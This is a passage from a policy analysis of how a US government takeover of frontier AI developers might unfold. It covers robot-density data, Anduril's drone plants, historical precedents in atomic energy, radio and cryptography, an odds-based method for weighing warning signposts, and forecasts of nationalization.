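The factories might also be abroad. In another of the post's scenarios, German workers build robots in German plants with instructions from American AI systems, because most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States. The US government could then control the models, but the machines would be under German jurisdiction.

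### What to measure

The best figures on factory automation come from the International Federation of Robotics, an industry association in Frankfurt. Its *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) gives yearly installations, and its *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) gives the number of robots per worker.

| Measure | Newest public figure |
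|---|---|
| Robots installed in a year | More than 600,000 worldwide in 2025: 354,000 in China, almost 38,500 in the United States, about 36,200 in Japan |
| Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers | World average 152; South Korea 1,066; Germany 469; United States 323; China 193 |
| Plants that run without staff | No reliable count |
| Share of drone or munitions output from automated lines | No public figure |
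| Time for production to double | No figure for automated output; the world's stock of robots would take about eight years at its 2025 growth rate of 9% |
| Share of automated output under government contract or ownership | No public figure |

Different countries lead in the first two rows. China installed about nine times as many robots as the United States in 2025 but has fewer per worker. Robot density shows how far machines have replaced people, but a country's capacity to make weapons depends more on its total number of robots. Even South Korea has only about one robot for every nine manufacturing workers.

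Density figures from different years can also mislead. In 2024 the federation gave China a density of 470 for the previous year. Its new figure, which uses employment data from China's National Economic Census, is lower even though the number of robots rose, so the new data must include many more workers. An observer who compared the two figures would wrongly conclude that Chinese industry had become far less automated.

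The evidence on plants without staff is mostly anecdotal. Naked Capitalism's *The Economist Wrecks Its Limited Credibility in Article on Dark Factories* (2026), a blog post, quotes The Economist on a "lights-out" factory that General Motors tried to build in Michigan in the 1980s. The robots could not tell car models apart, and the company eventually closed the plant. According to The Economist, most factories were still far from operating without staff. The blog post objects that China already has many such plants, but it is weak evidence of how many. Companies also use the term loosely, sometimes for a single unstaffed production line in a building full of people.

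Artillery shell production gives a rough idea of how quickly military output can grow without advanced AI. The US Army made about 14,000 large shells a month when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and about 28,000 by October 2023, so output took 20 months to double, even from a low base and with urgent government funding. If output of many kinds of weapon doubled every year while employment stayed flat, that would be much stronger evidence that machines were replacing workers.

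### Who commissions, owns and can redirect the output

Control depends on who orders the goods, who owns the factory, and who can make it produce something else, so a rise in automation alone does not transfer control.

| Plant | Who commissions the output | Who owns the plant | Who can redirect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anduril's Arsenal-1, Ohio | Mainly the US military | Anduril | Anduril, subject to export licences and government priority orders |
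| Lake City Army Ammunition Plant, Missouri | Mainly the US Army | The US government | The US government |
| A typical robot-equipped car factory in China | The carmaker, for the market | The carmaker, which may be private or state-owned | The carmaker in normal times, the state in a mobilisation |

#### An American drone plant

Anduril is an American company that makes military drones and software. Its Arsenal-1 plant builds the Fury, an uncrewed jet designed to fly alongside fighter pilots. According to Plant Services' *Anduril Industries opens Fury autonomous aircraft manufacturing facility in Ohio*, the company has committed $910.5 million, and the line can build up to 150 aircraft a year.

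The "autonomous systems" in Anduril's publicity are its drones, which people still build. WVXU's *Anduril Industries shows off first Ohio-built autonomous drone* (2026) reported that the plant had about 140 workers in July and could build 12 aircraft a month across three shifts. J News Network's *Anduril's Arsenal-1 workforce in Pickaway County passes 300 employees* (2026) reported more than 300 workers in October. The company has promised 4,008 jobs by 2035. Stone's *High-speed combat drone production starts at new US Anduril plant in days* (2026) reports that co-founder Matt Grimm attributes the company's speed to designs that are easy to manufacture, with aluminium instead of titanium and an engine from a business jet.

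Anduril's Ohio plant receives public money, but the state has no ownership of it. JobsOhio, the state's development corporation, granted $310 million, and a tax credit could be worth more than $450 million by 2055. Together, the grant and the credit could equal more than four-fifths of Anduril's own investment. In return, Ohio gets jobs but no say over what the plant builds.

The Pentagon has more influence as a customer. The US Air Force didn't commit to producing the Fury until 2026, after Anduril had begun building the plant, so the company risked money that would have been hard to recover elsewhere. A weapons manufacturer can't sell a combat drone to the public and needs a US licence to sell one abroad, so the government has the final say over most of the possible buyers, even without owning anything.

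The government is investing directly in Anduril's next plant. In October 2026 President Trump announced Arsenal-2, which Seapower's *Anduril, U.S. Navy Invest $6.6B to Expand America's Submarine Industrial Base* (2026) calls a "software-defined shipyard" for submarine components. Anduril is putting in $3.7 billion of the $6.6 billion (Gomes and Tiwary, 2026, *Anduril, US Navy invest $6.6 billion to boost submarine parts production*), which leaves $2.9 billion for the Navy. The Navy could keep any machines it buys and owns after a contract ends, but if it is paying for future deliveries, it remains a large customer.

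#### Plants the government already owns

At some American weapons plants, known as government-owned, contractor-operated plants, the government owns the land, buildings and most of the equipment, and a private company runs production under a contract. The Army's Lake City plant has made small-arms ammunition since 1941. In 2020 the Army replaced its operator, Northrop Grumman, with Olin Winchester, and production continued. Lockheed Martin builds F-35 fighters in an Air Force plant in Texas under a similar arrangement.

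These plants have existed alongside private manufacturers for more than 80 years, so a new one would often be a false alarm. They are still an example of physical control, because the government can dismiss the company and keep the factory. But if a developer ran an automated plant's AI from its own cloud, the developer could stop the plant even though the government owned it. To prevent this, officials would need a copy of the model as well as the building.

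#### China's robots

China's state news agency, Xinhua, reports in *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) that installations in China rose 20% in 2025. The president of the International Federation of Robotics credited a national robotics strategy begun ten years earlier. According to the federation's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026), the country's five-year plan for 2026–2030 steers AI research towards physical uses, with robots at the centre.

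The state set the direction, but the robots went mainly to civilian industry. Electronics factories installed 96,400 of them, car factories 78,900, and metal and machinery plants 78,700. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of the total, down from 57% in 2024, despite the emphasis on self-reliance. That percentage measures the suppliers' nationality, not whether the state owns the robots or the factories.

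China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property and direct companies to switch to military production. These powers apply whether or not a factory is automated, but robots make them more valuable, especially if a new program can retool a production line quickly. An order to a car manufacturer to start building drones would be the sign that control was passing to the state, while the number of robots would indicate only how much the order could achieve.

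### How early outsiders could see it

Factory construction usually gives long warning of weapons production. Anduril announced its Arsenal-1 factory in January 2025 and completed the first Ohio-built Fury drone 557 days later. The main hangar was still unfinished then, and a second building was only a shell, according to WVXU's *Anduril celebrates first military drone to come off Pickaway County production line* (2026). The whole campus is due to be finished in 2035.

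Commercial satellites can photograph the site of an automated factory from the day the ground is cleared. In 2021 researchers at the Middlebury Institute in California used satellite images to identify 119 missile silos under construction in the Chinese desert. Images of a factory show its size, its power lines and the traffic leaving it, but not who holds the contract or which AI runs the machines. A nearly empty car park beside a plant that ships more goods every month would suggest that few people work there.

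Permits and power contracts provide some of the missing information, as they can for a data centre, and in the United States many of them are public years before production. Subsidies are informative too. In 2025, outsiders could tell from Anduril's promise of 4,008 jobs that the company did not plan an unstaffed factory. For secret projects and countries with less open records, outsiders have to rely more on satellite images.

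Automated factories and weapons production appear too late to warn that a government is taking control of AI models. It could have taken over release decisions or classified the research long before it broke ground on a factory. They could, however, be an early sign of physical dominance. Suppose two countries start with equal industrial output that doubles every year, and one begins an automated plant that takes 18 months to build. If its rival starts building only when that plant opens, the rival falls 18 months behind and the leader produces about 2.8 times as much. If the rival starts within three months of seeing the construction, the leader produces only about 1.2 times as much.

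Satellite images would give less warning if industry grew faster. Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for industry that doubles weekly. At that rate, a three-month delay would span 13 doublings. The images would also give less warning if AI made existing factories more productive by directing the people already there, since that phase requires no new buildings. They would not show a change of command, because a government could redirect a finished plant with a contract or an emergency order without changing how it looks from above.

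## The order of events in atomic energy, radio and cryptography

The US government has tried before to take control of a new technology from the people developing it. In the 1940s it took over atomic energy completely. During the First World War the Navy took over the country's radio stations, ran them for almost three years, and then had to give them back. From the late 1970s officials tried to restrict what academics and companies did with cryptography, but by 2000 they had largely given up.

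### Atomic energy

#### Voluntary censorship

Physicists rather than officials took the first steps towards secrecy. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worried since the early 1930s that nuclear reactions might make a bomb possible. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard patented his ideas in Britain and persuaded the government there to keep the patent secret. Because of that secrecy, outsiders could not have seen this very early sign.

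In December 1938 researchers discovered fission, the splitting of uranium atoms. The following spring Szilard and a few friends asked physicists in America, Britain, France and Denmark to stop publishing on the subject. Most agreed, but the leading French physicist, Frédéric Joliot, refused. He doubted that everyone would comply, and a mistaken news report had made it seem that Americans were already publishing. His group's next paper, published on 22 April 1939, convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about it.

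The US government was slow to take an interest. President Roosevelt appointed a small uranium committee in the autumn of 1939, and it met only once before the following April. In February 1940 Szilard sent a paper on nuclear reactors to the *Physical Review* but asked the editor to hold it. Szilard (1940) explained that, since the government had shown interest, someone should first inquire in Washington "as a matter of courtesy". When he raised secrecy with the committee in late April, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

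They did so within weeks. The physicist Gregory Breit proposed that journals send him sensitive papers before publication, and a panel of physicists then decided by post which ones to hold back. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, Smyth's official account of the bomb project, dates the proposal to an April meeting of the National Research Council, a scientific body. Weart puts it around the beginning of June. The panel was withholding American papers on fission by that summer, about a year and a half before the United States entered the war.

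The secrecy had large effects. Enrico Fermi, an Italian refugee at Columbia University, had found that carbon would work in a reactor, and he reluctantly kept the result secret. German scientists measured carbon wrongly, gave up on it and turned to heavy water, which they never had enough of. But no government had the final say over any of these papers, so Breit's panel was an early sign of a transfer of control rather than the transfer itself.

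#### Money and clearances

The government then began to provide small amounts of money. The Army and Navy gave $6,000 for materials in February 1940. In June Roosevelt placed the uranium committee under a new body for military science, the National Defense Research Committee, which signed its first uranium contract, for $40,000, with Columbia on 8 November. By November 1941 there were 16 projects worth about $300,000 in total, while a single radar laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had a budget of several million dollars, as Smyth notes. Spending alone would have suggested that the military was more interested in radar than in atomic energy.

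Vetting began at almost the same time as the censorship. The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* reports that the new committee's rules required clearances for all employees and classification of sensitive material.

Officials did not always act on the results of security investigations. On 13 August 1940 Army Intelligence advised against employing Fermi or Szilard on secret work, in a report that Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, considers poor work. Less than three months later the government was paying for their experiments. In July 1943 General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project for the Army, ordered a clearance for J. Robert Oppenheimer, the director of the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, although investigators suspected him of Communist ties. Groves considered him "absolutely essential to the project". Szilard, whom Groves distrusted,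 never received clearance to go to Los Alamos, although his colleagues wanted him there. By then the military could overrule both the scientists and its own investigators on who worked on the project.

#### The Army takes over

Control of the atomic bomb programme passed to the Army in steps. Roosevelt approved Army involvement on 9 October 1941, according to *The Manhattan Project*, a history of the programme. The scientists' leaders wanted this because the Army was good at construction and at keeping secrets. On 17 June 1942 Roosevelt approved a plan for full-scale production. The Army created the Manhattan District to carry it out, and on 17 September the Secretary of War put Groves in charge of all the Army's work on the bomb. The remaining research contracts moved to the Army on 1 May 1943, which Smyth gives as the start of "complete Army control".

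Groves secured supplies almost at once. In September 1942 the Army bought more than 1,000 tons of Congolese uranium ore that a Belgian mining company had stored in New York, and Groves obtained the highest priority rating for the project's orders. The government then built and owned enormous plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington. Private companies ran them under contract, including DuPont, which ran Hanford for a fee of one dollar.

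The Army also decided who could learn what. An agreement of June 1943 listed what information the Chicago and Los Alamos laboratories could share and named the people allowed to share it. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, partly over such rules. Szilard later claimed that the rules had delayed the bomb by 18 months, though he was not a neutral judge.

By mid-1943 the government had the final say over what the laboratories worked on, who saw the results, where materials went and how to use the bomb. It had taken full control of the technology without nationalizing any contractor. The companies still ran themselves, and DuPont's shareholders still owned DuPont.

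#### The act of 1946

After the war Congress argued openly over whether soldiers or civilians should control atomic energy. A bill introduced in October 1945 left room for a strong military role. Many Manhattan Project scientists campaigned against it, and the civilian side largely won.

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* set out a programme of "Government control of the production, ownership, and use of fissionable material". It created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took ownership of all such material in the country and of the plants that produced it, apart from small research facilities. The section on production facilities, which the U.S. Code (2009) dates to 1 August 1946, therefore made state ownership the rule for plants not yet built. The act also introduced Restricted Data, a category of nuclear secrets that still exists.

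State ownership loosened later. Congress allowed private companies to own reactors under licence in 1954 and to own nuclear fuel in 1964.

#### What outsiders could see

TIME reported the voluntary censorship while a giant new cyclotron, a machine for smashing atoms, was still half built in California. It added that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it had gone from two issues a month to one. But the censorship covered every field of possible military interest, so news of it alone did not point to uranium.

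In early 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov searched foreign journals for new work on fission and found almost none. He concluded that the Americans had made the work secret, and that April he wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb programme. The lack of papers was unusually good evidence of secrecy because so many universities had stopped publishing on the same narrow subject. Soviet spies were supplying similar information, so the letter's influence is uncertain.

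The Army's takeover was much harder to see. On 28 June 1943 the head of the government's Office of Censorship asked editors not to mention atomic energy or atom smashing, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Media Censorship*. Compliance was voluntary, as Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy* notes. Thousands of editors learned from the request that the subject mattered. In the same period the government cut off uranium to potters, who had used it to make orange-red glazes.

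In March 1944 a Cleveland Press columnist published a story about a guarded "mystery city" in New Mexico (reprinted in Wellerstein, 2013, *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*). He named Oppenheimer, gave a rough location and estimated the population at 5,000 to 6,000. He also repeated rumours of poison gas and of a beam that stopped aircraft engines. He had found the site 18 months after Groves took command but could not tell what it was for.

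Most people learned of the project from the bombing of Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, almost 35 months after Groves's appointment. Smyth's report, which the government released within days, gave many of the earlier dates.

### Radio

#### A business with foreign owners

Radio was already a commercial business when the Navy sought control of it. By 1912 the only important American operating company left was a subsidiary of the British company Marconi, according to Howeth's *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963). Naval officers disliked depending on a foreign company and complained that stations interfered with one another.

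The first restrictions came in August 1914, when war began in Europe. The United States was neutral, and President Wilson barred radio stations from sending messages that favoured either side. The Navy enforced the rule. One Marconi station closed rather than accept the censors, and the company lost its case in court. According to United States Early Radio History, an online archive, the station reopened in January 1915, after Marconi agreed to follow the Navy's regulations. The Navy also took over two stations with German connections, at Tuckerton, New Jersey, in 1914 and Sayville, New York, in 1915.

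#### The bill and the takeover

The Navy openly sought more control over radio. On 21 November 1916 the Department of Commerce held a meeting on a government draft of a new radio law. The draft would have let government stations compete for commercial traffic, let the Navy buy any coastal station whose owner wished to sell, and let the president take over stations in peacetime. Marconi's general manager said that this would discourage private enterprise. Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels went further in a letter of 26 December, asking Congress to buy every commercial station within two years. He argued that the government had to control the stations before the first hint of hostilities.

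Congress had not voted on the bill when the United States entered the war on 6 April 1917. Wilson ordered the takeover that day, according to the maritime security forum CIMSEC, and the Navy took operational control on 7 April. An act of 1912 already let the president take over stations in wartime, so the new law was not needed. Anyone following the bill had 137 days' warning of what the Navy wanted, but the power the Navy used had been law for almost five years.

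In 1918 the Navy also bought the Federal Telegraph Company's stations and most of Marconi's coastal stations, though Marconi still owned its powerful long-distance ones. Howeth, a retired naval officer, writes that officials justified the purchases as a wartime necessity but also meant them to remove British influence and, if possible, establish a government monopoly.

#### The failed attempt to keep control

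Daniels asked Congress again in December 1918, a month after the armistice. Representative Edmonds of Pennsylvania accused him of buying the commercial systems without Congress's consent, after the committee had declined to approve such purchases. Marconi and an association of radio amateurs organised the opposition. Republicans, who favoured private industry, had just won both chambers in the midterm elections. On 16 January 1919 the House committee unanimously shelved the bill.

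In July 1919 Wilson approved the return of the stations to their owners on 1 March 1920. The Navy's control lasted nearly 35 months, about 15 of them after the fighting stopped. The railways, which the government had also taken over, went back to their companies on the same day.

The Navy's ownership took longer to end. It still owned most of the coastal stations, so Congress had to authorise them to carry private messages wherever commercial service was inadequate. Congress renewed this permission twice and made it permanent in 1927.

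#### The Radio Corporation of America

The Navy found another way to keep radio out of British control. In the spring of 1919 General Electric was close to selling its best long-distance transmitters to Marconi. Naval officers asked it not to and encouraged it to set up an American company instead. General Electric founded the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) on 17 October 1919, and RCA took over the American Marconi business that November.

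RCA's charter limited foreign shareholders to 20% of the stock and required its directors to be American citizens. An admiral attended board meetings to present the government's views but had no vote. Daniels had lost the argument for state ownership, but the government had helped decide who owned the leading company. Because RCA's managers decided how to run it, this was lasting influence rather than a second transfer of control. That influence is a reason not to treat March 1920 as a return to the prewar position.

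### Cryptography

#### The warnings of 1977

Cryptography started from nearly the opposite position. For decades governments employed most serious cryptographers, and the NSA expected to lead the field. In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published a method that let two people who had never met agree on a secret key over an open line. In 1977 three researchers at MIT built a practical cipher, now known as RSA, on related ideas.

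In July 1977 an engineer named Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional society, warning that publishing papers on cryptography or presenting them at international meetings might break the rules on arms exports. Journalists discovered that he worked for the NSA, which denied having asked him to write. The letter had no legal force, but MIT stopped mailing copies of the RSA paper for a time. On the advice of Stanford's lawyers, Hellman presented two of his students' papers himself at a conference that October, while the students stood beside him.

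#### Secrecy orders and voluntary review

In April 1978 the Patent Office placed secrecy orders on two private inventions. George Davida, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had designed a cipher device. Carl Nicolai and his partners in Seattle had designed a voice scrambler. Both men complained to the press, and the university publicly supported Davida. The government withdrew Davida's order in June and Nicolai's in October. That May, the Justice Department also advised the White House that applying the export rules to academic papers on cryptography would unconstitutionally restrain speech.

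The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then looked for a compromise. In January 1979 he gave an unusual public speech warning that open research could damage national security. A group of academics and officials began meeting in 1980 and recommended in February 1981 that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. Davida, a member of the group, dissented.

The 1981 arrangement resembled Breit's of 1940, but the reviewer was an intelligence agency rather than fellow physicists. The country was also at peace, whereas in 1940 most physicists thought that Germany might use what they published. The NSA could now see research before publication, but an author could ignore its advice and publish.

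#### Export controls

The government had more success with exports. Cryptographic products counted as munitions, so a company needed a licence to sell them abroad. In the 1990s, software firms could generally export only ciphers with short keys, often 40 bits. Each bit removed from a key halves the number of keys an attacker may have to try, so a 40-bit cipher is very weak. In August 1995 a French researcher broke one in eight days using idle computers.

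Controls on finished software soon proved hard to enforce because it was easy to copy. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a strong encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy in 1991, and copies quickly spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated him for almost three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charges. From 1993, the Clinton administration promoted the Clipper chip, which was designed to encrypt phone calls while the government held spare keys. Few people bought it.

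By then, businesses that wanted to sell online had joined academics and civil liberties groups against the controls. In May 1999 a federal appeals court held that the source code of an encryption program was protected speech. The court withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but on 14 January 2000 the Commerce Department published rules that let companies sell retail products with strong encryption to most countries after a one-time review. Controls remained for some buyers and destinations.

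In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, devised essentially the same cipher as RSA. Britain kept his work secret until 1997, but this did not stop three researchers in the United States from devising the cipher independently in 1977.

### The sequences compared

| | Atomic energy | Radio | Cryptography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | April to June 1940, by voluntary review | August 1914, by censorship of messages | April 1978, by two secrecy orders that the government withdrew the same year |
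| Vetting | June 1940 | Did not occur as a separate step | Did not occur for independent researchers |
| Control of supply | September 1942 | April 1919, by persuading General Electric not to sell transmitters to Marconi | Export licences before 1977, mostly relaxed in January 2000 |
| Operational command | September 1942, complete by May 1943 | April 1917 to March 1920 | Did not occur |
| Ownership | Plants from 1943, all production by law in August 1946 | 1918, most coastal stations | Did not occur |

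In atomic energy, about 29 months passed between the first secrecy, in April 1940, and Groves's appointment in September 1942. Another 47 months passed before the law of August 1946. If the count instead starts in June 1940 and uses complete Army control in May 1943 as the middle date, the intervals are 35 and 39 months. The second interval overstates how long state ownership took, because the government already owned the main plants by 1943. The law added a ban on anyone else owning such a plant.

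In radio, operational command came 32 months after the first censorship, and the last large purchase of stations came 19 months after that. The 32 months are close to the 29 to 35 months in atomic energy, but this is probably a coincidence. In both cases the United States entered a world war, on a date that depended on events abroad and not on how far secrecy had progressed.

The intervals of 29 to 32 months in the other two cases would have been badly misleading in cryptography. An observer who counted from the secrecy orders of April 1978 would have expected the government to take command by the end of 1980, but by then officials had withdrawn the orders and were discussing voluntary review.

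The order changes if events are dated by when outsiders could learn of them. Events in radio were almost entirely public, because the government acted through published orders, bills and hearings. The cryptography disputes became public because the people affected complained, though inventors who accepted secrecy quietly would not appear in the record. In atomic energy, outsiders learned of both the Army's command and the state-owned plants in August 1945. The ownership law came 12 months after that, and 47 months after the Army took command.

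### The limits of three cases

These cases were chosen because their outcomes are known and differ. They include none of the many technologies that officials considered restricting and then left alone, so they cannot show how often secrecy or vetting falsely signals a takeover. Secrecy came before both takeovers, but it also appeared in cryptography, where export licences were already in force and no takeover followed.

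Two takeovers are also too few to establish a pattern. A sign that comes before only 45% of all takeovers would still have about a one-in-five chance of coming before both of these (0.45 × 0.45 ≈ 0.20). Any score for a signpost based on this history is therefore rough.

War may explain these different outcomes better than any of the signposts. Both takeovers happened during world wars, when presidents had emergency powers and private owners had strong reasons to cooperate, while the cryptography disputes happened in peacetime. These cases cannot show whether the NSA would have gained command of academic cryptography if the country had been at war in 1978.

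The categories are also loose. Radio's first "secrecy" was a limit on what stations could transmit, and General Electric made its 1919 decision in response to persuasion, which another historian might leave out of the table. The table cannot include secret takeovers that nobody has discovered, so the history probably makes takeovers look more visible than they are.

### How AI differs

Frontier AI developers have large private revenues, unlike Columbia's physicists, who depended on government money by the end of 1940. The government could therefore move the physicists' work to the Army by transferring contracts. Anthropic's military contract was tiny compared with the money it raised from investors, so officials have much less power over it as customers. Revenue doesn't protect a company from a law, however. Marconi also had paying customers, and the Navy took over its stations in a day.

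AI companies also have customers all over the world, which makes some kinds of takeover hard to hide. The public did not use the atomic laboratories' work, so the Army could take charge of them without interrupting a service. When the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, users everywhere noticed within hours. Foreign customers also give companies a reason to resist, as they did for software firms in the 1990s. But an order that affected only unreleased models or research would not interrupt any service and could stay as quiet as the Army's takeover.

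A model's weights can be copied, unlike the uranium that the Army bought in 1942. Open weights that thousands of people have downloaded resemble Zimmermann's program, since no government can recall every copy. Training the next frontier model is closer to the work at Oak Ridge, because it needs huge, expensive sites that a state can find and control. A government might therefore control future models while older ones remain in circulation. Officials can also obtain a copy of a model's weights while the developer keeps its own, which was not possible with radio stations.

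Of the three technologies, radio most resembles AI in having been in wide commercial use before the armed forces sought control of it. Marconi was a private company with foreign traffic, existing law allowed a takeover, and Congress eventually sided with private owners. But the Navy gave the stations back after a war that had a definite end. Rivalry with China over AI might have no clear end, and a president who took control of a developer because of that rivalry would have no obvious date for returning it.

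## Which signposts come early and which come late

Three historical cases are too few to score signposts precisely, but an observer can still compare signposts by how often each one appears before a transfer of control and how often it appears when no transfer follows.

### The odds test

A signpost's hit rate, H, and false-alarm rate, F, both need a fixed period. With a period of one year, H is the chance that outsiders see the signpost in the year before a transfer, and F is the chance that they see it in a year that leads to no transfer.

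An observer starts with a prior, the probability they give to a transfer before looking for the signpost. They divide it by the probability of no transfer to get the odds, so a prior of 10% gives odds of 1 to 9. If the signpost appears, they multiply the odds by H/F. The rates in this example are invented.

| What the observer sees | H | F | H/F | New odds | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
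| A large military contract | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 to 9 | 18% |
| Clearance requests for a main research team | 0.5 | 0.05 | 10 | 10 to 9 | 53% |
| Both, if neither makes the other more likely | | | 20 | 20 to 9 | 69% |

The clearance requests precede fewer transfers than the contract does, but they are much better evidence because companies rarely make them for any other reason. A signpost that is equally likely whether or not a transfer is coming (an H/F of 1) doesn't change the odds of one, however dramatic it looks.

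The 69% is too high if the two signs share a cause, and they probably do, since a company with a classified contract needs cleared staff. Suppose that, once clearance requests have appeared, a contract follows 90% of the time if a transfer is coming and 75% of the time if it isn't. The contract then multiplies the odds of a transfer by only 1.2, which makes its probability 57%.

If a sign is absent, the odds of a transfer are multiplied by (1 − H)/(1 − F). If no military contract appears, the probability falls from 10% to just under 4%. If no clearance requests appear, it falls only to about 5.5%, because half of all transfers would happen without them.

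Any delay before outsiders learn of an event shortens the warning it gives them. American physicists began withholding papers on fission about 27 months before General Groves took command of the bomb project, but Flyorov wrote to Stalin about the missing papers only five months before Groves took command.

### Early warning in intelligence and economics

Intelligence agencies have used lists of signposts for decades. During the Cold War, American analysts listed the steps the Soviet Union would probably take before an attack and regularly checked how many it had taken. Cynthia Grabo, who spent much of her career on this work, described it in her handbook *Anticipating Surprise*.

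False alarms can weaken such a system, as Israel found in 1973. That spring, Israel called up some reservists in response to Egyptian military activity, but no attack came. In the autumn, Egypt massed troops along the Suez Canal under cover of an exercise. Israeli military intelligence knew of the build-up but thought war unlikely until the day Egypt and Syria attacked. It was reasonable to trust troop movements less after the spring, but the analysts also believed that Egypt would not fight without better aircraft and missiles. Their prior was therefore very low, and a sign with a modest H/F could not raise it far.

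The KGB made roughly the opposite mistake in the early 1980s. Under Operation RYAN, it told officers in Western capitals to look for preparations for a nuclear attack, including lights on late in government buildings. Lights stay on late for many reasons, so F was high. Some officers doubted that any attack was coming but reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them.

Economists have measured both rates for currency crises. In *Leading Indicators of Currency Crises*, Kaminsky, Lizondo and Reinhart (1998) studied 20 countries between 1970 and 1995 and counted a warning as correct if a crisis followed within 24 months. They ranked indicators by F/H, which they called the noise-to-signal ratio. Their best indicator, an overvalued currency, had a ratio of about 0.19, or an H/F of about 5. A warning from that indicator would raise a 10% prior to about 37%.

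The method did less well on crises that came after it was developed. Andrew Berg and Catherine Pattillo tested three pre-1997 models on the 1997 Asian crisis. Two gave no useful forecasts, and the third, which used the indicator method, was somewhat informative but unreliable. After the 2008 crisis, Andrew Rose and Mark Spiegel found that most of its commonly cited causes did not explain which countries suffered most. Those economists had dozens of crises to learn from, but there has been only one clear transfer of control over AI, which lasted 18 days, so any H or F for an AI signpost is a guess.

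### Forecasts and the choice of a prior

The prior matters as much as the signpost. If the prior were 28% instead of 10%, the military contract in the example would raise the probability to 44%, and the clearance requests would raise it to 80%.

The 28% is a historical base rate from *Will the US Government Control the First AGI?*, by a researcher on the Pivotal fellowship. The US government controlled 7.7 of the 27.5 important technologies invented between 1880 and 2023 that the study covered, counting technologies with several developers as fractions. "Control" meant being able to make at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment. The share was 35% during the world wars and the Cold War and 19% in other years.

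Of the eight most expensive technologies, the government controlled three, or 38%. Reclassifying a single case would change that to 25% or 50%. This base rate also includes technologies that never belonged to a private developer, so it is a poor estimate of how often governments take control from companies.

Anderson-Samways and Delaney, in *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, showed six professional forecasters and five policy experts similar historical data. Assuming that a very advanced kind of AI first appeared in the United States by 2035, the group gave a 34% chance that a government-led project would build it first. The experts averaged 40% and the forecasters 28%, and the average 90% confidence interval ran from 11% to 61%.

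The group divided the 34% into 14% for a government-led consortium, 9% for a single private contractor, 4% for a government laboratory, 4% for a nationalized company and 3% for legal compulsion of a company. An observer who watched only for nationalization would miss almost nine-tenths of the expected cases. The participants also thought a civilian department slightly more likely than the military or the intelligence agencies to run the project, so watching only the Department of War would miss about half of the cases.

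Public forecasts ask about takeovers more directly:

- In November 2025 the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 20% chance that the US government would take control of an American AI company or project before 2029, from 82 forecasters (Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025)).
- On Kalshi, an exchange where people bet money on events, the price for a similar question running to 2030 implied 37% on 18 March 2026, according to PredictMarketCap (2026). It was 40% in June, according to Octagon AI, a site that analyses such markets.
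- In February 2026 users of the play-money site Manifold put the chance of a takeover of OpenAI or its major technologies before 2030 at 21% (Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies*).

If the risk were the same every year, the Metaculus figure would mean about 7% a year and Kalshi's June figure about 14%. A prior of 10% for the coming year lies between them.

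These forecasts deserve limited trust. Only 419 contracts had changed hands on the Kalshi market by June. In April its price fell nine points and recovered them two days later, for no reason that Octagon AI could find. Manifold's estimate once jumped 15 points when Leopold Aschenbrenner published his essays, although no government had done anything. Estimates also depend on the definition of nationalization. A list on Metaculus, *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?*, gives 75% for the "soft" nationalization of some frontier company and 40% for the "hard" kind, but only two people had answered.

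These questions also require more than the transfer of one decision. Kalshi's rule requires the government to take "operational control" of a company or project. The Commerce Department's control over access to two Anthropic models in June 2026 would probably not have met that requirement. An estimate of the chance that any of the six decisions will pass to the government should therefore start above the market prices.

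### Predicted orders

#### A staged path

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, written soon after the June controls, predicts that the United States will take control gradually. Officials first gain visibility through reporting rules, evaluations and the disclosure of large computing clusters. They then move to conditional permission, deciding on risky deployments, trusted users and the release of weights. The next stage is operational integration, which includes classified development, dependence on military contracts and priority access to chips and power. Outright takeover becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs.

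The essay lists four triggers that could push Washington towards the later stages:

- a model crosses a widely recognised danger threshold, especially if its developer admits that a general release would be unsafe;
- officials learn too late about a training run or a jump in ability;
- the armed forces come to depend on frontier models;
- a shock comes from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough.

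Outsiders could see some of these signposts better than others. In April 2026, two months before the June letter, Anthropic announced that it would limit its Mythos model to selected organisations. Officials' ignorance of what laboratories can do is much harder to observe and may be permanent. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) quotes a former researcher who said that the government didn't really know what was happening inside the laboratories.

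#### A sudden project

Aschenbrenner expected a much more abrupt change. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he compared Washington's future response to the start of the Covid-19 pandemic, when officials did little and then, within weeks, shut the country down and spent trillions of dollars. He thought frightening demonstrations of AI, or the discovery of Chinese spies in American laboratories, would convince officials that superintelligence was close. The leading laboratories would then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would fund enormous computing clusters, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He expected this between late 2026 and 2028.

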